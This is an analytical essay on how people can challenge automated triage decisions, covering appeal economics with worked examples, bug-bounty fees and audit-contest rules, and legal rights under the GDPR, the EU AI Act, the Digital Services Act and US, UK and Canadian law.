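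An effort requirement works only if it is much harder to meet for people with unsound cases than for people with sound ones. Requiring a working crash meets this condition because someone who has found a real memory flaw can usually produce one, and someone who has invented a flaw cannot. Requiring a long written statement used to meet it to some extent, but a language model can now write one for anybody in seconds. Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, describes the same change in bug reports. When people wrote reports by hand, few would bother with one that had a 1% chance of being right, because devising the attack took more work than checking it.

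The main objection to fees and ordeals is that they also keep out people with sound cases who are poor, ill or busy. Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling as examples of ordeals in healthcare, and a person with a good income and flexible hours can bear these more easily. A two-hour form might take up one claimant's evening and cost another a shift's pay. Nichols and Zeckhauser concede that any workable set of restrictions will deny benefits to some people it should help. But they measure success by total welfare, and a claimant who is legally entitled to a benefit is still entitled to it even if the form deterred more impostors than claimants.

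### A worked example

Suppose, as an illustration, that software closes 5,000 cases in a month and 2% of the closures are wrong, so 100 are wrong and 4,900 are right. If 60% of the people with wrong closures appeal and 10% of the others do, reviewers receive 60 + 490 = 550 appeals. At 45 minutes each, these take 412.5 hours. If reviewers judged every appeal correctly, they would overturn 60 of the 550 closures appealed, or 10.9%.

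Now suppose the operator adds a filing cost, and the appeal rates fall to 50% for wrong closures and 2% for correct ones. Reviewers receive 50 + 98 = 148 appeals, which take 111 hours, and find 50 errors. If they instead checked 550 closures at random, they would expect to find 11 errors.

| Method | Cases read | Hours | Errors found | Hours per error | Share of cases reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
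| Free appeals | 550 | 412.5 | 60 | 6.9 | 10.9% |
| Appeals with a filing cost | 148 | 111 | 50 | 2.2 | 33.8% |
| Random audit | 550 | 412.5 | about 11 | 37.5 | about 2% |

Whether the filing cost is worthwhile depends on how many hours the reviewers have. With 412.5 hours, they can read all 550 free appeals and find ten more errors than under the filing cost, at about 30 extra hours per error. If they kept the filing cost and spent the 301.5 hours it saves on a random audit of the cases nobody appealed, they would find only about four more. With 111 hours, they can read only 148 of the 550 free appeals. If they read them in random order, they would find about 16 errors, compared with 50 under the filing cost.

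Those 50 successes could hide a serious unfairness. Suppose 20 of the 100 wrong closures affect people who can hardly afford the filing cost. Before the change, 12 of them appealed, along with 48 of the other 80. If the cost deters none of those 48 but only two of the 20 now appeal, the total is still 50. The overall appeal rate has fallen from 60% to 50%, but the rate among the 20 has fallen from 60% to 10%.

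In general, let *N* be the number of closures, *e* the share that are wrong, *a* the appeal rate for wrong closures, *b* the appeal rate for right ones, and *t* the hours each appeal takes. With accurate reviewers:

- Appeals = *N*[*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*]
- Hours = *tN*[*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*]
- Errors found = *Nea*
- Overturn rate = *ea* / [*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*]

The overturn rate equals the error rate, *e*, only if people with right and wrong closures are equally likely to appeal (*a* = *b*). In the example, the filing cost tripled the overturn rate although the software's accuracy did not change. The overturn rate can also fall because people with wrong closures lose hope. If only 6% of them appealed, reviewers would find 6 errors in 496 appeals. The overturn rate of 1.2% would suggest that the software was excellent, but 94 errors would remain.

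An operator could work backwards from an overturn rate, *v*, using

*e* / (1 − *e*) = [*v* / (1 − *v*)] × (*b* / *a*),

but it would need to know the ratio of the two appeal rates. It cannot learn this from the appeals alone, because they contain no information about wrong closures that nobody challenged.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they reversed 90% of the wrong closures they saw and 5% of the correct ones, 550 free appeals would produce about 78 reversals, nearly a third of them new errors. With the filing cost, there would be about 50 reversals, and only about a tenth would be new errors. Screening helps because reviewers see fewer correct closures that they might reverse by mistake.

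Shavell prefers appeals to better trials partly because better trials cost more in every case, whereas an appeal court hears only some cases. This argument is weaker when software makes the first decision, because a better model can improve every closure without using reviewers' time. If the error rate in the example fell to 1%, there would be only 50 errors, and the appeals process would find 30 of them. It would still receive 525 free appeals, so each error found would take 13 hours. Operators will be more tempted to cut the appeals process as the software improves, even though a wrong closure is as bad as ever for the person affected.

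### Appeals about rank

A successful appeal about a case's rank in the queue always pushes somebody else back. It therefore needs a different test from an appeal to reopen a wrongly closed case, because reopening one case does not require closing another.

Suppose 20 cases are waiting and each takes *L* hours to handle. Let *h*₁ to *h*₂₀ be the harm that each case causes per hour of delay. Moving the last case to the front lets it start 19*L* hours sooner, which avoids harm of 19*L* × *h*₂₀. Each of the other 19 cases starts *L* hours later, which adds harm of *L* × (*h*₁ + … + *h*₁₉). The move helps overall only if

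19*L* × *h*₂₀ > *L* × (*h*₁ + … + *h*₁₉).

Dividing both sides by 19*L* shows that the last case must cause more harm per hour than the average of the other 19.

A case can pass this test even when the front is not the best place for it. Suppose the first case causes 100 units of harm per hour and the next 18 cause 1 each, so the average is about 6.2. If the last case causes 10, moving it to the front saves 72 units for every hour that a case takes. Moving it to second place saves 162, because the most urgent case keeps its position. If the last case causes only 5, it fails the test for the front, but moving it to second place still saves 72. A reviewer checking C's rank should therefore ask where C belongs, not only whether it should go first.

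The order that minimises total harm can be found by comparing adjacent cases in the queue. Suppose cases 1 and 2 take *s*₁ and *s*₂ hours to review, and each hour of delay does harm *h*₁ in case 1 and *h*₂ in case 2. Handling case 1 first delays case 2 by *s*₁ hours, which does *h*₂*s*₁ harm, while the reverse order does *h*₁*s*₂. Case 1 should go first if *h*₁/*s*₁ is greater than *h*₂/*s*₂. Queueing theorists call this the cμ rule. Reviewers should next take the case with the highest *c* × μ, where *c* is the harm done by an hour's delay (*h* here) and μ is the number of such cases a reviewer could finish in an hour (1/*s*).

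This gives C's reporter a way to move up the queue that also helps the reviewers. If a working exploit halves the time needed to check C, C's priority doubles. Because the reporter's extra effort saves reviewers time, it is not an ordeal in Nichols and Zeckhauser's sense. Exaggerating C's severity would also raise its priority, but without saving anyone time.

The rule can minimize total harm and still leave C unread forever. An operator that guarantees a maximum wait has to accept some extra harm elsewhere.

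Hearing an appeal about a case's rank delays the whole queue. Suppose 20 cases each take an hour to review, and the last one, C, causes 10 units of harm per hour of waiting while the others cause 5 each. Moving C to the front reduces total harm by 190 − 95 = 95 units. A 15-minute hearing delays all 20 cases and adds about 26 units, so the move is still worthwhile. An hour-long hearing adds 105, which is more than the move saves. Appeals about rank therefore have to be very quick, and if deciding where C belongs takes as long as reading C properly, the reviewer should read it instead.

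### Ways to ration appeals

Free appeals are the easiest to defend when the decision affects someone's income, and an operator can reduce the reviewing time they take without charging anyone. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2009) compares direct appeal, where the court hears every appeal in full, with discretionary review, where it looks at each request before deciding whether to hear the case. In the worked example, suppose a five-minute look at each of the 550 appeals lets through 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the others. Reviewers would then read 152 appeals in full and find 54 errors, in 160 hours overall. They would find more errors than they did with the filing cost, in less than half the time that full review of free appeals takes. This relies on reviewers spotting most sound cases in five minutes, which is plausible for a repeatable crash but less so for a complicated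 benefit claim.

Shavell (2010) also notes that an appellant's gain from a reversal may differ from society's. B's reporter might not bother to appeal over a $50 bounty even if the unpatched flaw endangers millions of users. A fee based on the reporter's gain would not account for the risk to those users.

**Limited challenges.** An operator could allow each person a few appeals and not count successful ones against the limit. A reporter with ten closed reports would have to use what they know to choose the strongest, but would not have to pay. Apple has applied a similar limit at an earlier stage, with a quota on reports. A limit does little in a benefits office, where most people have only one claim, and a spammer can get around it by opening more accounts.

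**Refundable deposits.** Cohen, who created the file-sharing system BitTorrent, proposes a deposit of around $100 on bug reports, with refunds for anyone who made an honest mistake. If people who appeal got a deposit back only when they succeeded, those with unsound appeals would lose more on average, even though the operator cannot tell who they are when they file. At the success rates used earlier, a $100 deposit would cost people with sound appeals $20 on average and people with unsound appeals $95. A $600 deposit could deter the unsound appeal over $10,000 without deterring the sound one over $200, which no flat fee could do. But the person owed $200 would have to find $600 first, and would lose it if the reviewer wrongly rejected the appeal.

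Cohen's more generous refunds would be fairer to people who are honestly mistaken but would require someone to decide who was honest. Cohen expects arguments about this and would fall back on a fee if they became too frequent. Cohen also warns that scammers could set up bounties for fake projects and keep the money.

**Charges on entry.** Jump Crypto charges anyone reporting a flaw in Firedancer, its software for processing transactions on the Solana blockchain, 1 SOL, or about $100, according to 吳 (2026) in *AI垃圾訊息攪局 Jump Crypto對Firedancer漏洞報告開徵1 SOL提報費*. The charge is non-refundable, even if the report turns out to be invalid, out of scope or a duplicate. The payment is "burned", meaning permanently removed from circulation, so Jump Crypto does not profit by rejecting reports. The company also limits reports to 3,000 characters.

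Jump Crypto introduced the charge after a $1 million contest in April and May 2026, in which 162 researchers sent 809 reports. The reports covered 127 distinct security issues, and nearly half of the valid reports were duplicates, which implies roughly 250 valid reports and 560 invalid ones. The backlog peaked at 299 reports. At 1 SOL each, the same 809 reports would have cost about $500 per researcher.

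The charge should deter speculative reports of minor flaws more than those of serious ones. A report is worth sending for a $1,000 reward only if its chance of success is above 10%, but for the top reward of $300,000 a chance of one in 3,000 is enough. Jump Crypto also doubled its standard rewards until November 20, which halved the chance of success a reporter needed.

Because this charge is on reporting rather than appealing, it cannot separate sound appeals from unsound ones in the way Shavell describes. It reduces the number of first decisions reviewers have to make. Reporters who pay it know less than an appellant would, because they cannot tell whether somebody else has already reported the flaw. If Firedancer wrongly merged B into A, B's reporter would lose the charge as well as the bounty. Immunefi, a bounty platform, has a rule for Firedancer's programme that would help. Without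 clear evidence of an earlier report, Firedancer must treat a report as valid rather than as a duplicate. The spring contest avoided much of the problem by paying for duplicates of bugs that were still unfixed, under Immunefi's *Audit Comp* terms.

**Effort requirements.** The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, requires reporters to make a small non-refundable burn and provide proof. For most targets, they must demonstrate the flaw from start to finish, either on a small local test network or with a reproducible test of the blockchain's state; testing one isolated piece of code is not enough. Requiring proof screens reports better than a long form because proof is hard to fake and saves the reviewer work. However, according to its submission form, the foundation discards reports that lack a clear proof or fall outside the programme's scope, and does not reply. If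 somebody misread a valid proof, the reporter would hear nothing and would not know what to challenge.

### Challenges in audit contests

In an audit contest, many researchers examine the same code for a share of a prize, and judges decide which findings are valid and which are duplicates. The contests are useful for comparison because their rules say exactly what a merge costs. Drastic Watermelon (2025), in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*, gives a common formula for a high-severity finding that *n* people report:

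points for each person = 10 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ / *n*.

The only reporter of a finding gets 10 points, while two reporters of the same finding get 4.5 each and three get 2.7 each. If a judge wrongly merged finding B into finding A, both reporters would drop from 10 points to 4.5. A's reporter would therefore have a reason to support an appeal by B's reporter, unlike in an ordinary bounty, where the first reporter takes everything. The other contestants would gain from the mistake, because points determine each contestant's share of a fixed prize.

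The formula also gives contestants a reason to cheat. When one other person has found the same flaw, a contestant who reports it from two accounts gets 2 × 2.7 = 5.4 points, instead of the 4.5 for reporting it once. Drastic Watermelon points out that contestants who learn about duplicates while the contest is running can do this with much less risk. The notice that B's reporter needs to challenge a merge would therefore also help cheaters, unless judges withheld it until submissions had closed.

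Code4rena, which invented these contests, does roughly that. Contestants may not comment until the judge has made preliminary decisions. They then have 48 hours to comment, free of charge, before the judge finalises the results. They can usually read all the submissions by then, so B's reporter could compare B with A directly. Code4rena controls the volume with rules instead of fees. Reporters carry the burden of proof, and a finding fails if the judge would have to do further research or coding to confirm it. The platform may suspend people for spamming, including during the comment period, and contestants may not recruit others to comment for them.

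By default, Code4rena drops the comment period when a contest covers code already in use. Open submissions could expose that code's users to attack, but a wrong merge would also hurt those users most.

Sherlock, a rival platform, gave a lead judge the final say on contest findings. It now lists its audit contests as deprecated and has replaced them with a service called Audit Engine. According to a comment on Cohen's post, Sherlock discouraged spam differently, by paying researchers only if they had at least two valid findings and more than 20% of their submissions were valid. A researcher with two valid findings could therefore lose payment for both if one was wrongly rejected. The contests offer examples of how to limit challenges, but success rates for challenges on either platform are hard to find, so it is unclear how many errors they correct.

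### Where random audits fit

Random audits find few errors per hour, but they estimate the error rate directly, which appeals cannot do. In the worked example, about 19 audits in 20 would find between 5 and 17 errors among the 550 closures, for an estimated error rate of 0.9% to 3.1%. If the audit found exactly 11, the operator could infer that there were about 100 errors in total and that about 40 remained after it had corrected 60 on appeal.

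An operator that charges for appeals, or makes them laborious, also needs an audit to learn who is being deterred. It would see the same 50 successful appeals whether the people who dropped out were spread evenly across incomes or were nearly all poor. An auditor could check who received wrong closures and did not appeal, but one month's sample would include only about two of the 20 people who could hardly afford to appeal. The operator would have to combine several months of audits, or sample more closures from that group, to tell whether the fee or effort was stopping them. AppealMod, a field experiment in content moderation, tested how added effort affected real appeals.

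## What the law lets people challenge

No law gives people a general right to challenge triage. Legal rights usually apply to a decision about a person, such as refusing a benefit or deleting a post, and triage mostly happens before such a decision. The software merged report B into report A, and nobody has read report C. Whether the person who filed B or C can use a particular rule depends largely on what the rule counts as a decision and how much of it a machine must have made. Benefit claimants have better prospects than either reporter, at least in Europe.

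### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way (reproduced in the DPO Centre's *Article 22 EU GDPR*). The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the result and should consider any new information the person provides, according to PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*.

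A program that refuses and closes a benefit claim with no human involvement clearly makes an automated decision. The case is less clear when a program only ranks claims, because a person still decides each one that reaches the front of the queue. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar division of labour in *SCHUFA* (2023). A German credit agency had calculated how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender that received the score refused the loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not count as having made a decision.

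A ranking score could count as a decision on the same reasoning. If staff have time only for the top half of a list, the score determines which claims they leave unread, however carefully they decide the others. But the applicant in *SCHUFA* got a refusal, while a low-ranked claimant gets a delay, so a court would have to find that the delay affected the claimant about as seriously as a refusal. Three months without rent money would probably meet that test, but an extra week probably wouldn't.

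The court also treated Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects. Scholars had disagreed about this, and Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) stressed in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that the answer has far-reaching consequences for individuals and for the organisations that use these systems. It matters especially in triage, because people who do not know that software closed their case cannot benefit from a right they have to invoke.

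In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court explained what people can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Huang and Grote discuss. If the agency claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

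B's reporter may not be able to use these rulings, because a bug report is about software. The best argument is that a bug report reflects its author's knowledge and reasoning. In *Nowak* (2017), the court held that a candidate's written exam answers were personal data partly because they did the same. B's reporter would then have to show that losing the bounty had a significant effect, which is easier at $10,000 than at $50, and that no person was meaningfully involved in the merge. The library's users have no case under Article 22, since the merge is not a decision about any of them.

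### Explanation rights under the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some AI-assisted decisions, even when a human made the final decision. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, someone can ask for an explanation if an organisation decided their case on the basis of output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

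The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not include a right to appeal. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would affect how much an organisation has to disclose, but a claimant would still need another law to get the decision changed. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, the right is likely to have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems.

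Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse it. A reviewer at a benefits office must therefore be able to move a claim up the list, but the claimant has no right under Article 14 to make the reviewer do it.

Most of the high-risk uses relevant here are on a list in Annex III of the act, which includes deciding eligibility for essential public benefits and setting priorities in emergency response. A provider can claim an exemption for software that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. In May 2026 the Commission consulted on how to apply these rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat common triage tasks as follows:

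| What the software does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Assesses applications for unemployment or income support and prioritises them when staff are short | High-risk |
| Flags applications for sickness benefit for a fraud check by a person | High-risk |
| Alerts a call-taker that an emergency call still waiting in the queue is life-threatening | High-risk |
| Prioritises patients in an emergency department | High-risk |
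| Recommends which office or official should assess a benefit application | Outside the benefits category |
| Schedules medical appointments | Outside the emergency category |
| Finds incomplete forms so that they can go back to the applicant | Can be exempt |
| Marks exact duplicates among the attachments in a visa file | Can be exempt if it does not rank, filter out or hide documents |

The draft helps claimants in C's position. The Commission classifies the prioritisation of benefit applications as high-risk because it affects the "granting, timing or effective access" to benefits, so delay counts as well as refusal. It also accepts that flagging a claim for a fraud check can lead to delay or suspension, even if a person then investigates. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category.

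Merging is harder to classify. The act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give duplicate detection as an example of a narrow procedural task. In the Commission's example, however, the software detects exact copies of attachments and is not allowed to hide them. Suppose two sisters at the same address each claim housing support, and software merges the younger sister's claim into the older one's, so nobody assesses the younger sister's claim. This software does much more than mark a duplicate, and its provider should not be able to rely on the exemption. The draft guidelines also require providers to assess connected modules together if their joint output materially influences decisions, so a provider could not avoid the rules by selling the duplicate detector separately from the ranking tool.

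The possible exemption for incomplete forms deserves more attention than it is likely to get, because a claimant may lose weeks if software wrongly flags a page as missing and sends the form back, even though nobody has refused the claim. The risk is small if the software only checks for empty boxes, but software that evaluates whether a medical letter is good enough is already assessing the claim.

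In emergencies, an explanation comes too late to help the patient. It could still help a family learn why an ambulance took 40 minutes, or help a lawyer find other cases with the same mistake. Better protection for patients would have to come from the testing and oversight duties that apply before anyone calls.

Security queues are almost entirely outside these rules. Annex III covers some AI safety components in critical infrastructure, but a recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces excludes components used only for cybersecurity. The Commission's examples of excluded components include software that detects unauthorised access, and it separately excludes tools for managing trouble tickets in digital infrastructure. Even if a security tool did qualify, Article 86 would not apply to it, because that article excludes the whole critical infrastructure category.

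AI systems can also be classed as high-risk through product safety law. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reported on a Commission document that would treat AI cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices as high-risk. Such components could then face more testing, but this would not give B's reporter a right to an explanation, because Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III. Content moderation is not listed there either.

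### When the AI Act rules apply

The EU postponed many of these duties in July 2026 through a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus on AI. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules on classifying Annex III systems and the duties on their providers and users, including those in Article 14, apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026.

The omnibus does not mention Article 86, whose original start date was also August 2, 2026. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the changes leave other dates as they were. Article 86 therefore appears to apply already, but it may not yet cover any systems, because it is limited to "high-risk" systems and the article that makes Annex III systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A claimant could reply that the Annex III list already exists and is public. The text allows both readings,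 although the claimant's makes the word "high-risk" nearly redundant.

The act applies to a high-risk system already in use when the new rules start only if someone significantly changes its design afterwards. Systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design stays the same. Read literally, this exception covers the whole act, not just the postponed part. A benefits office that starts ranking claims in 2027 and does not significantly change the software's design might therefore owe claimants no explanation under Article 86 until August 2030.

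A public authority that introduces a newly designed high-risk system in 2028 probably has to comply with the AI Act at once, because the August 2030 deadline is in a paragraph about existing systems. Summaries of the dates can be misleading on this point. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* gives August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities generally. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the act takes full effect.

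### Complaints about online content

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people in moderation queues much clearer rights. Suppose Ana reports a threatening post as illegal. Under Article 16, the platform must confirm receipt of her notice if she left contact details, and must decide on it in a timely, diligent and objective way. It must then tell her the decision and how to challenge it, and disclose any automation it used to process the notice or decide on it.

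If the platform removes the post or makes it less visible, Article 17 entitles its author to a statement of reasons, which must disclose whether automation was involved. If the platform leaves the post up, Ana can challenge that decision. Article 20 gives both of them at least six months to complain for free through the platform's internal system. This is unusual, because most appeal systems are open only to the person whose content or claim the operator rejected. The equivalent in the vulnerability queue would be letting the library's users contest a decision not to act on B's flaw.

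The platform may not decide these complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. This rule is weaker than it sounds, because a platform could have software sort the complaints and draft the answers, have staff approve them in bulk, and then argue that this was real supervision. But unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule does not depend on how much the decision affected anyone, so Ana need not prove serious harm.

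She can also take the dispute to an independent body under Article 21. The body's decision does not bind the platform, but it charges users little or nothing, and a platform that loses has to pay the fees. The fee rule fits Shavell's model in making mistakes more expensive for the operator, but it does little to discourage weak complaints. Article 23 deals with those by requiring platforms to suspend, after a warning, the processing of notices and complaints from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones.

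Article 22 of the same act sets part of the queue's order. National regulators give "trusted flagger" status to organisations with expertise in particular kinds of illegal content, and platforms must give priority to their notices in those areas. An ordinary user cannot object merely because a trusted flagger went first. But if trusted flaggers sent enough notices to occupy every reviewer, Ana's notice would wait indefinitely, as C does.

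The complaint right applies only to decisions that a platform takes after receiving a notice, so Ana has no decision to challenge while her notice sits unread. She could complain to her national regulator under Article 53 that the platform has broken its duty to handle notices on time, but that is slower and the regulator may not take up her case.

She has a better argument if software wrongly merged her notice into one about a different post by the same account. The platform must tell her its decision about the content she reported, and a decision about the other post does not meet that duty. She may have to notice the mistake herself, though. Most small platforms are also exempt from the rules on internal complaints, outside dispute bodies and trusted flaggers.

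### Bounty hunters as platform workers

The Platform Work Directive, another EU law, might help B's reporter if the reporter works in Europe. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. The directive is best known for its rules on drivers and couriers, but it also covers online work and, in part, self-employed people.

Under Article 11, a platform must explain decisions that an automated system took or supported. If it refuses to pay for someone's work, it must give written reasons. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. A merge that costs B's reporter a bounty looks very much like a refusal to pay for work. C's reporter could at least ask for an explanation if the ranking significantly affected their earnings.

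It is unclear whether the directive covers bug hunters. A bounty platform works remotely, acts for client companies and arranges payments to individuals, which fits the directive's definition of a labour platform. To be covered, it must also use automated monitoring or decision-making, and organising people's paid work must be an essential part of its service. A platform could argue that it does not organise the work, since hunters choose their own targets and hours and most reports earn nothing. That argument is weaker for an audit contest, in which the platform chooses the code, dates, judges and prize formula. A project that pays no bounties, such as curl today, is almost certainly outside the directive.

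### Britain, the United States and Canada

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version of Article 22, which had generally banned significant, solely automated decisions. Organisations can now make most of these decisions, subject to safeguards, though stricter limits remain for those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so an organisation should not be able to avoid the rules by having an official approve every result without looking at it.

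If software refused and closed a British claimant's case, the claimant would have much the same rights as one in the EU. A claimant whose case the software ranked low is in a weaker position, because *SCHUFA* does not bind British courts. The courts may still find its reasoning persuasive, particularly where staff never read the lowest-ranked claims.

In the United States, the main protection in public programmes comes from the Constitution, which requires the government to give people notice and a chance to object before depriving them of certain interests, including benefits they already receive. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* describes a 2024 workshop where lawyers, officials and technologists discussed how this should work with AI. One participant, a woman with severe physical disabilities, explained how difficult it was to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency after it automated its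 assessments of need.

The organisers recommended that claimants be able to raise any facts relevant to the legal standard, including facts the software ignores. This would let claimants present what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. The organisers also thought contractors should not be able to block challenges by claiming trade secrecy.

Constitutional protection is less certain for people waiting in a queue. The Supreme Court has recognised a protected interest in benefits that someone already receives, but has not settled whether first-time applicants have one. Several lower courts have held that they do if the law entitles everyone who qualifies to the benefit. Even then, applicants would usually be contesting a refusal, and it would be much harder to persuade a court that a low rank was itself a deprivation.

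An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office also requires federal agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, when they use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A model that determines which claims staff never reach could qualify. But agencies can waive the requirements, and a claimant probably could not sue to enforce a management memorandum.

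California's privacy regulations will let people opt out of some automated decisions about matters such as credit, housing, healthcare and work, unless the business instead lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions must comply by January 1, 2027. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They could cover a system that automatically closes a job application, but are less likely to cover one that ranks candidates if a manager then reviews them properly. They do not apply to public benefits agencies.

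Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is broader in that it covers systems that federal departments use to make or support administrative decisions about people and businesses, so a department cannot avoid it by leaving the last step to an official. Departments must assess and publish each system's likely impact, explain decisions to those affected, and tell them how to challenge the result. A person must make the final decision for systems at the two highest of the four impact levels. The directive applies only to the federal government, and it provides for challenges to the administrative decision. An applicant still waiting for a decision may learn from the published assessment that software is sorting the queue, but may not be able to appeal their place in it.

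### Challenging a place in the queue

American courts have dealt with queues since long before AI. Under federal law, they can compel an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably. In *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), public interest groups complained that the communications regulator had taken years to decide whether AT&T should repay customers for alleged overcharging. The appeals court in Washington set out the factors that judges still use:

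- The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
- A timetable set by Congress may show what is reasonable.
- Delay is less tolerable if it threatens health and welfare than if only economic interests are at stake.
- The court should consider how speeding up one case would affect work of equal or higher priority.
- It should also consider which interests the delay harms, and how badly.
- The delay can be unreasonable even if the agency did nothing improper.

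These factors resemble the queueing model in the previous section, since a judge has to weigh the harm of delaying one case against the harm to the cases it would overtake. But judges have much less information than the model assumes, because they hear in detail about the person who sued and little about everyone else in the queue.

Courts usually refuse to order a late agency to move faster, as they did in *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991). The Food and Drug Administration had missed the legal deadline of 180 days for deciding on Barr's generic drug applications. The court agreed that the agency was late, but reasoned that moving Barr to the front would only push every other applicant back one place, with no overall gain, and that the agency knew better than the judges how to divide its staff.

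Moving a case up the queue produces an overall gain if waiting does more harm in that case than in the ones it overtakes. Someone who wanted a public agency to handle their vulnerability report sooner would have to show that this was true of their report, for example with evidence that attackers were already using the flaw.

A person who can prove that the agency broke its own ranking rules should be in a stronger position than Barr. Suppose a benefits office puts homeless applicants first, but its software wrongly records one of them as having a permanent address. Moving that applicant up would still delay others, but they were ahead only because of the mistake. A court could order the office to correct the record and apply its own rules, without choosing any priorities for it. Few applicants will have this proof unless the office tells them what it has recorded.

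Decisions not to act are even harder to challenge when a complaint asks the government to take action against someone else. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had not approved for that purpose, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, partly because such decisions involve choices about how to spend limited resources. A statute can rebut the presumption by setting guidelines for how the agency uses its enforcement powers.

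If software at an American regulator closed a complaint about a dangerous product, the person who complained would therefore probably have no case. The presumption does not stop claimants from contesting the refusal of their own benefits. In content moderation, the EU takes the opposite approach and lets people who report content challenge a platform's decision not to act. However, that right is against a company and does not directly affect anyone else's place in the queue.

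One American rule covers a decision closely related to algorithmic ranking. The Social Security Administration uses a predictive model to find disability claims that are very likely to succeed and easy to verify, and fast-tracks them. Under 20 CFR 404.903, the decision whether to fast-track a claim is not an "initial determination", so the agency may reconsider it, but the claimant has no right to an administrative appeal or judicial review. Claimants can appeal if the agency later refuses the claim, but that appeal does not remedy the months they waited.

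The rule makes sense because an appeal about the fast track could take longer than a decision on the claim itself, and because people who are not selected are supposed to be no worse off than they would have been without the fast track. The second reason fails if the agency moves examiners to the fast track without replacing them. Everyone else then waits longer, and people whose conditions the model often misses will do worst. An audit could detect this problem even though individual appeals can't.

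Some legal systems treat silence as a decision, like the 60-day rule suggested earlier for C. If an EU institution misses the deadline for answering an appeal over access to documents, the applicant may treat the silence as a refusal and go to court. In the Netherlands, applicants can challenge a public authority's failure to decide on time, and an authority that ignores a formal reminder may owe them a daily penalty. These rules give someone in C's position in a public queue something to challenge, but officials who want to avoid penalties may deal first with the people who know how to send a reminder.

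Lawsuits may have the same effect. An agency facing a delay case can end it by deciding the plaintiff's application, which is often cheaper than defending its timetable. The plaintiff then moves ahead without any judge finding that they should. Immigration lawyers often say that this happens, but reliable data on how much time a lawsuit saves are scarce. To measure this, researchers would have to compare plaintiffs with similar applicants who had waited as long and did not sue, since some plaintiffs were about to get a decision anyway. If suing does work, it helps those who can pay a lawyer and makes people further back wait somewhat longer.

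### What a vulnerability reporter can use

Few of these laws help someone whose security report a private company has merged or ignored. In the EU, that person can at least get an intermediary. Under the NIS2 Directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law, each member state must name a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) to coordinate the disclosure of vulnerabilities. If the reporter or the software maker asks, the team can put them in touch, help the reporter and negotiate a disclosure timetable. It must also follow up reported vulnerabilities diligently.

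A coordinator could compare A and B in confidence, which makes it the closest existing match to the neutral reviewer that supporters of contestability want. But the directive gives it no power to order the maker to reopen B or pay a bounty. Its staff also have limited hours, so a reporter who takes every disagreement to the coordinator only shifts the shortage of staff time there.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to handle vulnerabilities effectively throughout a product's support period (definition reproduced in Springlex, 2024). They must also run a process for receiving vulnerability reports and fix vulnerabilities without delay, in proportion to the risk. Since September 11, 2026, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the Act's other duties start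 on December 11, 2027.

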